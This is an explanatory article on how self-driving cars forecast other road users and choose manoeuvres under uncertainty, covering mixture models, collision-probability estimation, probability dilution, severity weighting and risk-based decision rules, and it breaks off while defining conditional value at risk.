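# Planning under prediction uncertainty in autonomous vehicles

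## How a self-driving car predicts other road users and picks a manoeuvre

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a car whose software does the steering, accelerating and braking. The software has to choose a movement before it can know what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do. Planning under prediction uncertainty is the branch of robotics that studies how to forecast other people's motion, express uncertainty about the forecast, and get through traffic safely and without undue delay despite that uncertainty. Engineers call the car making the decisions the ego vehicle. The other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are road users. A candidate manoeuvre is one trajectory (a path with a time attached to each point) that the ego vehicle could follow over the next few seconds.

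### One planning cycle

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at a junction to turn onto a main road. Another car is approaching along that road and slowing down, and there is a side street just before the junction. The other car may turn into the side street, which would let the ego vehicle go at once, or it may drive straight on and pass right in front of the ego vehicle.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the classical sequence in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and the software matches the data against a map to locate the car. Perception software then finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Tracking links these detections over time to give each road user a short history. A prediction module extends the histories into the future, usually by about three to eight seconds.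 At 50 km/h a car covers about 42 metres in three seconds and 111 metres in eight, so the forecast can easily extend beyond the next junction. The planner uses the forecasts to choose a trajectory, and a controller turns it into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes the planner used by Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries. The planner proposes a broad set of manoeuvres that a lorry could physically perform, scores them all and starts to follow the best one. It repeats this process many times per second with new sensor data, so the ego vehicle drives only the first moment of each plan before a new one replaces it. This helps a good deal with uncertainty, since half a second of waiting may be enough to show whether the approaching car has begun to turn, but it helps less once the ego vehicle is halfway across the lane.

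*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the cycle of prediction and planning in two formulas. In the first, Y ~ P(S, I), the future trajectories Y of the road users follow a probability distribution P, which a neural network computes from their past states S and their surroundings I. In the second, the planner chooses the car's own trajectory T from those that satisfy the vehicle's dynamics and the planner's safety constraints. It selects the one with the lowest cost C(T, P, I′), where I′ stands for information such as the road layout and the route. The cost includes a term for risk, which is the hard part to define. Because C depends on P, the planner receives the whole distribution rather than just one forecast per road user.

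### Why a single best guess is not enough

A prediction model has to output several possible trajectories for each road user, with probabilities, although a single forecast would be much simpler to handle. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reason, which is that a car in a lane marked for both straight-on and left-turning traffic has the same past trajectory whether it then goes straight or turns left.

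A single forecast can also place a car where no driver would go. Suppose that four seconds from now the approaching car is equally likely to be on the main road or in the side street, and that these two positions are 12 metres apart. Engineers often train a network to keep its average squared error small. If the network predicts the midpoint, it is always 6 metres off, so its squared error is 36. If it predicts either of the two possible positions, its squared error is 0 half the time and 144 the other half, which averages 72. Training therefore favours the midpoint, which is on the pavement at the corner. A planner that relied on this forecast would treat the main road as empty and pull out.

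Choosing the more likely behaviour avoids the absurd path, but it is still dangerous. If seven in ten cars turn off at this spot, the best single guess is that any given car will turn off, and the ego vehicle will then pull out in front of the three in ten that don't.

### Forms of predictive distribution

The probabilities that a model assigns to a road user's possible future trajectories make up its predictive distribution, and each distinct behaviour within it, such as turning off or driving straight on, is a mode. Shao and colleagues use a common form, the Gaussian mixture. For a road user's position y at one future moment it reads

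p(y) = w₁·N(y; μ₁, S₁) + … + w_K·N(y; μ_K, S_K)

K is the number of modes. Each weight w is the probability of one mode, and the weights add up to 1. N is the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with its centre at μ, and the covariance S sets the size and direction of the spread around that centre. In the example the model might give turning off a weight of 0.7 and driving on 0.3, with an oval of likely positions around each path. Shao and colleagues connect the two layers of the formula with two kinds of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what will happen that more training data would not remove. The ovals capture small irregularities in how people drive and noise in the sensors, and the weights capture the choice between behaviours. (Doubt about whether the model itself is right is epistemic uncertainty, and no single mixture of this kind measures it.)

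Another option is a model that generates as many sample trajectories as the planner needs. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, presents MotionLM, which treats a trajectory as a sentence and small movements as its words, and forecasts traffic much as a language model continues a text. Samples can represent a distribution of any shape, not just the oval of a Gaussian, but they can miss rare behaviours. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100 will be missing from about 37% of batches of 100 samples.

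Occupancy maps divide the road into small cells and estimate the probability that something will be in each cell at each future moment, instead of predicting individual trajectories. This suits crowds, where tracking each pedestrian is difficult. But if a map gives a 30% chance that one cell will be occupied at two seconds and a 30% chance that another will be occupied at three seconds, it doesn't show whether both would be occupied in the same possible futures. The probability of a collision along a path through both cells depends on this overlap.

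Nobody can label a recording with the correct probabilities, because it shows only what one driver did on one occasion. Training by maximum likelihood doesn't need such labels. The network takes the scene up to some moment as input and outputs a distribution over trajectories. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that this distribution placed on the trajectory the road user took, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce it over a very large number of recordings. If 70 out of 100 cars turn off in scenes the network can't distinguish, a weight of 0.7 on turning off gives an average loss of 0.61 per scene, while an overconfident 0.95 gives 0.93. Training also adjusts the width of the ovals. Narrow ovals give a high loss when the road user strays outside them, and overly wide ones raise the loss by spreading the density thinly. With enough data, the probabilities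 should come out close to the frequencies in the recordings, but they may not be accurate for scenes unlike those recorded.

Mixtures are awkward to train. Many developers use a winner-takes-all rule, which corrects only the mode nearest to the recorded trajectory. Shao and colleagues object that the best mode isn't known in advance, so the neglected ones may mislead the planner. They correct all the modes in proportion to their weights, first with a squared-error loss and then with a weighted sum of each mode's log-likelihood. As printed in the paper, the second loss is a sum of logarithms, whereas the mixture's true log-likelihood is the logarithm of a sum. In a scene with two possible futures, each mode scores best under this loss by sitting between them and covering both. Nothing in the loss rewards keeping the modes apart, so the model could again predict the midpoint on the pavement.

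### Separate and joint predictions

The predictions described so far cover one road user at a time. Suppose two other cars reach a narrowed stretch of road from opposite ends, and either might go first. Separate (or marginal) predictions correctly give each car a 50% chance of going rather than waiting. But if the planner multiplies these probabilities as though the cars were independent, it gets a 25% chance that both go and meet in the middle and a 25% chance that both wait. In real recordings, neither happens often. A joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of behaviour, and here it would give nearly all the probability to one car going while the other waits. A planner with only the separate predictions may brake for a very unlikely crash between the other two cars.

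Eight road users with six modes each give about 1.7 million combinations, so a joint model has to pick out a few plausible ones or sample them. Vanhoucke's slides compare marginal prediction with a joint "dialogue", in which the forecast for each road user depends on what the others do.

If a self-driving car edges forward, an approaching driver may slow down, and a forecast that ignores the car's plan cannot account for this. NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, writes in its safety report that it uses learned predictions to understand how an autonomous vehicle's actions affect other road users.

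### Measuring forecasts and testing planners

The usual scores for a forecast are distances. If ŷₜ is the predicted position at time step t, yₜ the recorded one and T the last step, then

average displacement error = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

final displacement error = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

A forecast that is wrong by 1, 2, 3 and 6 metres at four successive steps has an average displacement error of 3 metres and a final displacement error of 6 metres. For a model that predicts several modes, researchers commonly report the error of the mode closest to the actual path.

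These scores are convenient and widely used, but they miss much of what a planner needs. In the junction example, the forecast on the pavement has a final error of 6 metres every time. A forecast that always picks one real path has an error of either 0 or 12 metres, which also averages 6, so the score does not distinguish a path nobody takes from one that half the drivers take. The closest-mode version is worse in another respect, because it ignores the weights, which determine whether pulling out is reckless. A model that outputs both real paths scores a perfect 0 whichever one the car takes, even if it weights them 0.99 and 0.01 and drivers actually split evenly between the two.

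Displacement error is measured in an open-loop test, which compares a system's output with a recording without letting the output affect what happens next. Developers can also test planners this way, by measuring how far the proposed ego trajectory lies from the one a human driver took. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar test in which new software replays fleet data in "shadow mode" before release, and engineers assess the safety and comfort of the trajectories it would have chosen. Such tests are cheap and use real traffic. However, they can penalise a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one, and they can't show where a small mistake would lead, because the recording continues as if the mistake had not happened.

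In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the ego vehicle, in a simulator or on a track, and the planner must then continue from the resulting position. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares a replay of recorded data to stepping into a video, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the ego vehicle. In a closed-loop simulation as Waymo uses the term, the other traffic reacts when the ego vehicle swerves or brakes. Some researchers use the term more loosely, to include simulators in which the ego vehicle moves freely among road users that only repeat their recorded paths. Even with reactive traffic, the result is only as good as the simulated drivers, whose behaviour comes from a prediction model.

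### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular system, prediction is a separate component that passes explicit forecasts to a planner. An end-to-end system uses one jointly trained network to turn sensor data into the ego vehicle's trajectory, or even into steering and acceleration commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that the industry shifted decisively towards end-to-end systems in 2024 and 2025. Their main reasons are that engineers cannot write rules for every rare situation, and that a network trained on the whole driving task can develop internal representations suited to driving rather than to an intermediate task. The second reason has some merit, because training a prediction module on displacement error gives the same weight to a car two streets away as to one about to cross the ego vehicle's path.

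An end-to-end network is harder to inspect. It may learn from recordings that drivers wait at junctions like the one above, and output "wait" without ever producing a probability that the approaching car will drive on. Some internal quantity may well represent that probability, but engineers have no explicit number to compare with what happened, and a planner has none to weigh against delay. Raquel Urtasun, the head of the self-driving company Waabi, which has a rival product to sell, makes a similar complaint about black-box systems that go directly from sensor data to an action in Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026).

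Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, in which error signals travel back through the whole network, rather than an architecture. A network can have distinct parts and output explicit forecasts of other road users, and still be trained end to end.

Waymo's robotaxis combine end-to-end training with explicit representations of objects and road elements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses sensor data quickly, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a "World Decoder" that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the ego vehicle. Error signals pass through all of these components in training. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, likewise lists "agent predictions"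 and driving actions among the outputs. Abdel Madjid and colleagues' description of Waymo as modular is therefore out of date. Tsui also rejects pure end-to-end designs and says that a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path "risks a collision". Neither post explains how likely a collision has to be before this layer intervenes, or how the predicted probabilities affect the choice of trajectory.

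Aurora combines learning with fixed rules. Bagnell explains that the scoring function is learned mostly from expert human driving. Training adjusts it until the trajectories that experts chose come out as the most probable. Engineers add rules, which Aurora calls invariants, for things like staying on the roadway. The planning section of Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the same combination but does not describe how the planner handles an uncertain forecast. The planner at Motional, a robotaxi developer, instead uses the prediction network's internal summary of the scene to generate and rank ego trajectories.

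Tesla's system is the closest to a pure end-to-end design. In a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, described a single network in which training signals flow from the controls back to the sensors. The entry on version 14.3 of the driving software in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists better reinforcement learning (training by reward), a sharper vision encoder and up to 20% less delay in computation, but includes nothing about forecasts of other road users or uncertainty. The London company Wayve also trains a single network for the whole task. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but could find no details of how it works.

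NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack alongside an end-to-end one. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), the company's Matt Cragun told an industry summit in September 2026 that each stack generates a trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates them and selects one in real time. NVIDIA's safety report also recommends adding "high-quality uncertainty quantification" to AI driving systems, but doesn't name a method. Outsiders can examine methods line by line only in the research literature, and these documents give little idea of how much of that research the cars use.

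## From predicted futures to the risk of a manoeuvre

Most published methods for estimating a manoeuvre's risk from a forecast start from collision probability, the chance that the ego vehicle and another road user will be in the same place at the same time. The planner computes it separately for each candidate manoeuvre, because pulling out now and waiting carry different risks under the same forecast.

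### Collision probability at one moment

Take one candidate manoeuvre and one future moment t. The manoeuvre fixes where the ego vehicle will be, and the forecast gives a distribution for the centre of the other vehicle. Some positions of that centre would make the two bodies overlap. If O is the set of these positions, the collision probability is the share of the predictive distribution that lies inside O. For a Gaussian mixture it splits by mode:

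P(t) = w₁·∫_O N(y; μ₁, S₁) dy + … + w_K·∫_O N(y; μ_K, S_K) dy

Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at the junction, and at the worst moment the chance of overlap is 1% if the approaching car turns off and 40% if it drives on. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on these behaviours, the collision probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7%, nearly all of which comes from the less likely case where the car drives on.

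The integrals are hard to compute exactly because cars are long and can turn. Whether the rectangles representing two cars overlap depends on the other car's heading as well as its position, so each integral is over three variables, two for position and one for heading. With 100 candidate manoeuvres, 10 road users, 6 modes and 16 time steps, the planner would have to compute 96,000 of these integrals in every cycle.

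Shao and colleagues estimate the collision probability by placing copies of the predicted Gaussian at the front, middle and rear of the other car, integrating each over the ego vehicle's footprint, and averaging the three results. This is quick to compute but can greatly underestimate the probability. If the other car's front is certain to end up inside the footprint, and its middle and rear are certain to stay outside, a collision is certain but the average is only one third.

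Monte Carlo sampling avoids the geometry by drawing many possible positions and headings, checking each one for overlap, and taking the fraction that overlap as the collision probability. It works for any shape and any distribution, but rare events need many samples. Estimating a probability p to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 100/p samples, which is 10,000 for 1% and 100 million for one in a million. The estimate also varies slightly from one cycle to the next, even when the scene stays the same.

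If each car is represented by a circle drawn around it, its heading no longer matters, because rotating a circle doesn't change the area it covers. The collision probability is then the integral of a two-dimensional Gaussian over a disc whose radius is the sum of the two circles' radii. *MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) traces this formula to orbital mechanics, and it suits satellites better than cars. A car 5 m long and 2.2 m wide needs a circle with a radius of 2.73 m, which extends 1.63 m beyond each side of the car. Two such circles overlap whenever the cars' centres are less than 5.46 m apart, so ordinary traffic in the next lane counts as a collision. In one of Kern and Birkner's tests, the cars passed with 1.1 m between their sides, yet the single-circle formula gave a collision probability of 1.

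A row of smaller circles fits a car better than one large circle and still covers all of it, but takes longer to compute. Kern and Birkner use one small circle per car and slide it along the centreline to the point nearest the other car. This leaves part of the body uncovered, so the estimated risk can be too low if the other car's heading differs from the forecast. With a standard deviation of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) in heading, their bound on the error reached 49.6%. They propose an extra safety distance that cuts the bound to 0.3%. For their cars, the formula gives a distance of 3.5 cm when the standard deviation is 0.05 radians, but about 41 m at the 0.5 radians they tested. The method therefore suits a car whose heading is known accurately. If the car might be pointing in any direction, a single circle enclosing all of it is safer and wastes far less space than a 41 m margin.

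### Probability dilution

A more basic difficulty remains even if the software computes the integral perfectly. Consider a case in one dimension. The expected gap between the centres of two vehicles is 3 m, and they overlap if the true gap is anywhere between −2 m and 2 m. If the true gap follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then

collision probability = Φ((2 − 3)/σ) − Φ((−2 − 3)/σ)

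where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The result is about 16% when σ is 1 m and 30% when it is 2 m. It peaks at 32% near 2.7 m and then falls, to 26% at 5 m and 15% at 10 m. At first, a wider distribution pushes more probability into the overlap zone. Beyond the peak it spreads the probability over so much road that less and less of it lies in any particular four metres.

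In two dimensions the decline is steeper. Suppose a pedestrian's predicted position has a standard deviation of 7 m in every direction, about the distance a person walks in five seconds. If a collision means coming within 2 m, a path straight through the expected position has a collision probability of 1 − exp(−2²/(2 × 7²)), or 4%, so a planner with a 5% limit would accept it.

Satellite operators call this effect probability dilution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, write that researchers supporting the Space Shuttle had developed the disc formula by 1992, and that operators now typically move a satellite when the formula gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. They illustrate dilution with two cars in a large car park. Cars known to be at opposite ends are certainly not side by side. If we know only that both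 are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side either, but only because any two cars seldom are.

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson made the best-known attack on the practice in 2019. As C4ISRNET's *We don't really know what we don't know in orbit* (2020) reported, they argued that the existing formulas cannot be used to positively identify a safe passage. Balch wanted operators to meet a stricter standard at every close approach: "Prove to me this conjunction will not result in a collision." The three also proved a more general result, the false confidence theorem. When a probability distribution expresses belief about a fixed but unknown quantity, there are always some false statements that are very likely to receive a high probability, and "these satellites will miss each other" can be one of them.

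Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reproduced the effect in a simple simulation. The simulated satellites collide if they pass within 2.00 units of each other, and the true distance is 1.99. As the measurements became noisier, the standard Bayesian method gave a higher average probability of a miss. The paper proposed instead using a confidence distribution, which is defined by its fixed error rate. In this borderline case, it gives more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time. For a measured distance of 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard method gives a collision probability just below 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision.

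Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) showed in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this protection covers only one-sided statements, such as "the distance is below 2". When the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they accepted that a satellite operator only needs to answer the one-sided question, so their objection does not rule out the proposal for collision avoidance.

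Hejduk and colleagues, who work on collision avoidance for NASA, defend the existing practice. They argue that an operator needs positive evidence before moving a satellite, because each avoidance manoeuvre interrupts the mission and carries risks such as a stuck thruster. They add that operators already face far more danger than they can detect, since models estimate about 500,000 debris fragments of 1 cm or more, while the catalogue holds about 22,000 objects. They therefore recommend treating a diluted probability like any other. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* argues from theory for a similar position, suggesting that ordinary probabilities are enough for avoiding satellite collisions.

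Much of this disagreement comes from counting different sets of encounters. If the forecasts are accurate, about 4% of the encounters for which the formula gives 4% end in a collision, however wide the distributions were. But among encounters that are in fact heading for a collision, the formula rates more as safe when the distributions are wider. A planner designed to minimise crashes on average can use the collision probability as it stands, but an engineer who wants to know how often the car would overlook a real danger needs the share of encounters heading for a collision that the formula rates as safe.

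For cars, a distribution that is too wide is the more practical worry. An engineer who distrusts a forecast may widen its distribution to be safe. In the one-dimensional example, widening it from 1 m to 2 m raises the computed risk, as intended, but widening it from 2 m to 10 m halves the risk.

One remedy from satellite work is to shrink the distribution, keeping its shape and the expected miss distance fixed, until the collision probability peaks, and then use that peak value. In the example, the planner would use 32% for any standard deviation above 2.7 m. When Hejduk and colleagues applied this rule to past close approaches of twelve NASA spacecraft, it roughly doubled the number of avoidance actions in the dilution region. They thought this increase was too large for satellites, given how many more objects a new radar would soon detect. Waiting a few more seconds at a junction usually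 improves a car's forecast and does little harm, so the case for demanding evidence of safety is stronger there than in orbit. That case weakens once the car is halfway across the road, because stopping there is dangerous too.

### Keep-out ellipses

The planner can also avoid dilution by keeping the ego vehicle out of a region around the other vehicle's predicted position. It draws an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability p. It then enlarges the ellipse by the overlap region, to allow for the size of both vehicles, and rejects any manoeuvre that puts the ego vehicle's centre inside. A more uncertain forecast always gives a bigger ellipse, so it can never make a manoeuvre look safer.

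This rule is sufficient because, if the ego vehicle stays outside the enlarged region, a collision can happen only if the other vehicle is outside its ellipse, which has probability 1 − p. But the rule is stricter than necessary because it treats every position outside the ellipse as a crash, even though most of them are nowhere near the ego vehicle. The table compares the two approaches in the one-dimensional example, with p at 95% and a collision limit of 5%.

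| Standard deviation | Smallest gap the keep-out rule allows | Smallest gap at which the collision probability is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 2 m | 5.9 m | 5.3 m |
| 5 m | 11.8 m | 9.8 m |
| 10 m | 21.6 m | 15.3 m |

The excess grows from about 30 cm to more than 6 m. If the distribution is wide enough, the 5% limit allows any gap. At a standard deviation of 40 m, for example, the collision probability never exceeds 4%, while the keep-out rule requires a gap of 80 m.

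A keep-out region of this kind can be made smaller and still guarantee that the probability of no collision is at least p. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) use such a region in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* and incorrectly state that it is minimal. If the map is rescaled so that the predicted distribution is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, an ellipse holding 95% of the probability becomes a disc of radius 2.45, and the overlap region becomes a parallelogram. When the ego vehicle is on the edge of the keep-out region, the parallelogram just touches the disc, and a straight line separates the two. The whole parallelogram therefore lies at least 2.45 standard deviations from the centre in one direction. A Gaussian variable falls that far from its mean in a given direction only 0.7% of the time, so the collision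 probability is at most 0.7%, while the guarantee allows 5%.

The same argument also works with a smaller region. A Gaussian variable exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in a given direction 5% of the time, so a disc of that radius is enough to hold the collision probability to 5%, and the corresponding ellipse contains only 74% of the distribution. Keeping the vehicles apart for every position inside the chosen 95% ellipse does require the larger region, but that is a stronger requirement than holding the collision probability to 5%.

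Shah and colleagues wanted the region to give an exact constraint, so that any odd driving in their closed-loop experiments would come from badly sized forecasts and not from the planner's approximations. Their constraint avoids the inflated shapes of an earlier method, but it still adds caution of its own, and more as the forecast widens. They also impose the limit separately on every mode, whatever its probability. A behaviour with a probability of 1% can therefore block a manoeuvre as firmly as one with a probability of 70%, although even a certain collision in the rare mode would add only 1 percentage point to the total collision probability.

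Using satellite data, Hejduk and colleagues tested a version of the rule that requires an avoidance action whenever the 95% ellipse touches the disc around the protected satellite. It required 6.4 times as many actions as the ordinary 1-in-10,000 threshold three days before closest approach, and 10.2 times as many one day before. These ratios show that a sufficient rule can be far from efficient, but they don't transfer to road traffic, where the limits and distances are quite different.

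### From single moments to a whole manoeuvre

So far each calculation has covered one moment, but a manoeuvre lasts several seconds. Suppose a planner checks sixteen time steps and finds a collision probability of 1% at each. The probability of a collision during the manoeuvre is at most the sum, 16%. If the steps were independent, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If the same 1% of possible futures produced the overlap at every step, it would be 1%.

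In real traffic, prediction errors tend to be correlated over time. A driver who brakes later than predicted will be ahead of the forecast at two seconds and still ahead at two and a half. One crash can also span several time steps, because the forecast trajectories pass through each other. A 5 m car travelling at 10 m/s takes about 0.7 seconds to pass through a stationary car 2.2 m wide across its path. If the time step is 0.1 seconds, this crash adds to the sum about seven times. Halving the step would roughly double the sum without making the manoeuvre any more dangerous.

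Shao and colleagues take the largest value over the time steps, which is 1% in the example. This gives the correct risk if the steps are fully correlated and underestimates it otherwise. If the approaching car could hit the ego vehicle either early, by accelerating, or late, by braking and then driving on, the maximum would count only the more likely of the two crashes. The maximum can also understate the risk of a manoeuvre that stays close to danger for a long time, because such a manoeuvre scores the same as one that passes through danger briefly.

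Another option is to model collisions as a non-homogeneous Poisson process, in which events arrive at a rate λ(t) that changes along the manoeuvre. The probability of at least one collision is then 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt). *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) uses this model to estimate the chance of contact at any time during a planned overtaking trajectory in autonomous racing. Because λ(t) is a rate per second, the result no longer depends on how finely the software divides time. But a Poisson process assumes that events in separate stretches of time are independent, and a persistent forecast error violates that assumption.

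Sampling whole trajectories accounts directly for the correlation between moments. The software draws complete futures, follows the ego vehicle through each one, and calculates the fraction in which it overlaps another road user at any step, so a crash that spans seven steps counts once. This requires a model that forecasts whole trajectories, because occupancy maps and separate Gaussians for each moment leave out that correlation.

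Shah and colleagues apply p to each time step and each road user, so a p of 95% doesn't guarantee 95% for the whole manoeuvre. Over ten steps with one other vehicle, the permitted 5% risks add up to 50%. Their region actually limits the risk at each step to 0.7%, so the true bound is about 7%. This unnecessary strictness at each step happens to offset some of the risk that builds up over time.

When there are several road users, adding their collision probabilities gives an upper bound on the chance of hitting at least one of them, whether or not their movements are connected. The bound is close when the probabilities are small, and Shao and colleagues add up the risks from all road users. A planner needs joint predictions to improve on this bound. For example, if two oncoming cars will never enter a narrow gap together, the ego vehicle hits at most one of them in any possible future, so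 the sum is exact.

### Severity and whose risk counts

A collision probability treats a scraped bumper and a fatal crash alike. To tell them apart, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as the expected severity of a collision:

R = ∫ s(θ, v_e, v_o)·p(z) dz

The integral runs over all combinations z of position, heading and speed that produce a collision. The severity s depends on the angle θ between the vehicles and on their speeds v_e and v_o. If s is the same for every collision, R is proportional to the collision probability.

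In their worked implementation, Tolksdorf and colleagues base severity on kinetic energy, which increases with the square of speed. A car has 2.8 times as much energy at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, so a 2% chance of an impact at 30 km/h is a smaller risk than a 1% chance of one at 50 km/h. The planner may therefore prefer the manoeuvre that is twice as likely to end in a collision. Severity also depends on the point of impact. The implementation covers each car with overlapping circles for the front, middle and rear, and gives each pair of circles its own severity function, so that a front-to-side crash can count for more than a front-to-rear one. When several pairs touch at once, it averages their severities, which can understate a bad impact that comes with a mild one.

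Shao and colleagues also multiply probability by harm, which they calculate from the masses, relative speed and collision angle. However, they calculate harm only for the most likely state of the other road user. If severity rises with the square of speed and the impact speed is 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, using only that state understates the average severity by about 8%. The error is small here, but it is always an underestimate.

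A collision can also harm the people involved to different degrees. Suppose one path has a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.9 to the cyclist and 0.01 to the ego vehicle's passengers. Another path has a 3% chance of a light collision with a car, with a harm of 0.1 to the people in each vehicle. The ego vehicle's passengers face a risk of 0.0001 on the cyclist path and 0.003 on the car path, so a planner that counts only their risk will choose the cyclist path. It would choose the car path if it counted only the risk to everyone else, which is 0.009 on the cyclist path and 0.003 on the car path.

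*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in simulation. The egoistic planner minimises risk as estimated from the ego vehicle's side, the altruistic one from the other road users' side, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. All three are also designed to make progress along the route. Across 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a motorway, the collective planner exposed the ego vehicle to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the egoistic planner did, but reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned in front of an approaching car, while the collective one stopped to let it pass. Progress fell only slightly in the T-junction scenarios, from an average of 52.3 m with the egoistic planner to between 51.7 and 52.0 m with the collective one. The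 altruistic planner put so much risk on the ego vehicle that the combined risk was the highest of the three.

These percentages refer to the planner's own risk score, not to crashes or injuries, and a planner that minimises a combined score ought to do well on it. The score for another driver also depends partly on how uncertain that driver is about the ego vehicle's next move, which the researchers set by hand at three levels. That uncertainty can change the chance of a collision only by changing what the driver does, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react. Part of the measured benefit is therefore closer to sparing other drivers a fright than to sparing them an injury. That may still be worth having, but it is separate from preventing injuries.

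The scoring formula also divides the total risk by the number of road users, so adding a distant, harmless car to a scene with one dangerous car halves the weight of that danger relative to progress. Using the total instead would avoid this.

Work on pedestrians has moved the risk calculation from simulation to a real car. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) used German accident records to pick the four most common types of serious collision between cars and pedestrians, which accounted for 75.4% of the 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured in the data. They built a test car for these situations, including ones where an obstacle hides the pedestrian until late. In normal driving, the car steers itself while a person works the pedals. When the software detects that the car's trajectory would collide with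 the pedestrian's predicted one, it generates a set of emergency braking and steering manoeuvres. It estimates the risk of each manoeuvre, and of continuing as before, from the spread of the pedestrian's possible positions, then carries out the option with the lowest risk.

The researchers kept the steering within the lane and limited how sharply the car could turn, so that a human driver could take over if the system failed. In their tests, allowing for uncertainty in the pedestrian's path was safer than using a risk measure that ignored it, and steering could avoid some collisions that emergency braking alone could not. Where a collision was unavoidable, steering could still turn a frontal impact into a side one, a benefit that a planner based only on the probability of a collision would not take into account.

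## Rules for choosing between risky manoeuvres

A planner that has estimated the probability and severity of a collision, and the delay, for each candidate manoeuvre still needs a rule for choosing between the manoeuvres. Two planners with identical forecasts and risk estimates can make opposite choices because their rules differ.

### One left turn under five rules

Suppose the ego vehicle is planning to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Using invented probabilities, the oncoming car may turn off before it reaches the ego vehicle's path (90%), continue straight at a steady speed (9%) or accelerate (1%). The ego vehicle can turn now, creep forward to get a better view, or wait.

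| Manoeuvre | Collision probability if the car turns off | If it drives on steadily | If it accelerates | Overall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0068 | 0 s |
| Creep forward | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00019 | 2 s |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 s |

To weigh crashes against delay, the planner needs a common unit. Let the cost Z be in seconds, and let an engineer price a collision at 10,000 seconds. The simplest rule is to choose the lowest expected cost, which is the average over all outcomes:

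E[Z] = p₁·z₁ + … + pₙ·zₙ

The expected cost is 68 seconds for turning now, 3.9 for creeping and 8 for waiting, so the planner creeps. If the engineer raises the crash penalty to 100,000 seconds, the expected costs become 680, 21 and 8, and the planner waits. It switches from creeping to waiting at a penalty of about 31,600 seconds. Expected cost ignores the spread of outcomes, so at the original penalty a guaranteed 68-second delay counts the same as a 0.68% chance of a crash.

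The mean-variance rule adds a penalty for spread:

E[Z] + β·Var[Z]

The variance Var[Z] is the average squared distance from the mean, and β sets its weight. With a penalty of 10,000 and a β of 0.001, the scores are 743, 23 and 8, so the planner waits. This rule penalises unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones, because both raise the variance. Its choice also depends on the unit. If the engineer measures everything in minutes and leaves β at 0.001, the planner creeps, because the mean shrinks by a factor of 60 and the variance by a factor of 3,600.

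A chance constraint needs no price for a collision. It forbids any manoeuvre that breaks the limit

P(collision) ≤ ε

and the planner takes the quickest of the rest. A limit of 0.001 permits creeping, while a limit of 0.0001 leaves only waiting. The rule ignores how bad the crash would be and treats any risk below the limit as free. Even if creeping saved only a tenth of a second, a planner with a limit of 0.001 would accept a 1-in-5,300 chance of a crash to save it.

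Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. Its formal definition uses the value at risk (VaR), which is the lowest cost that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

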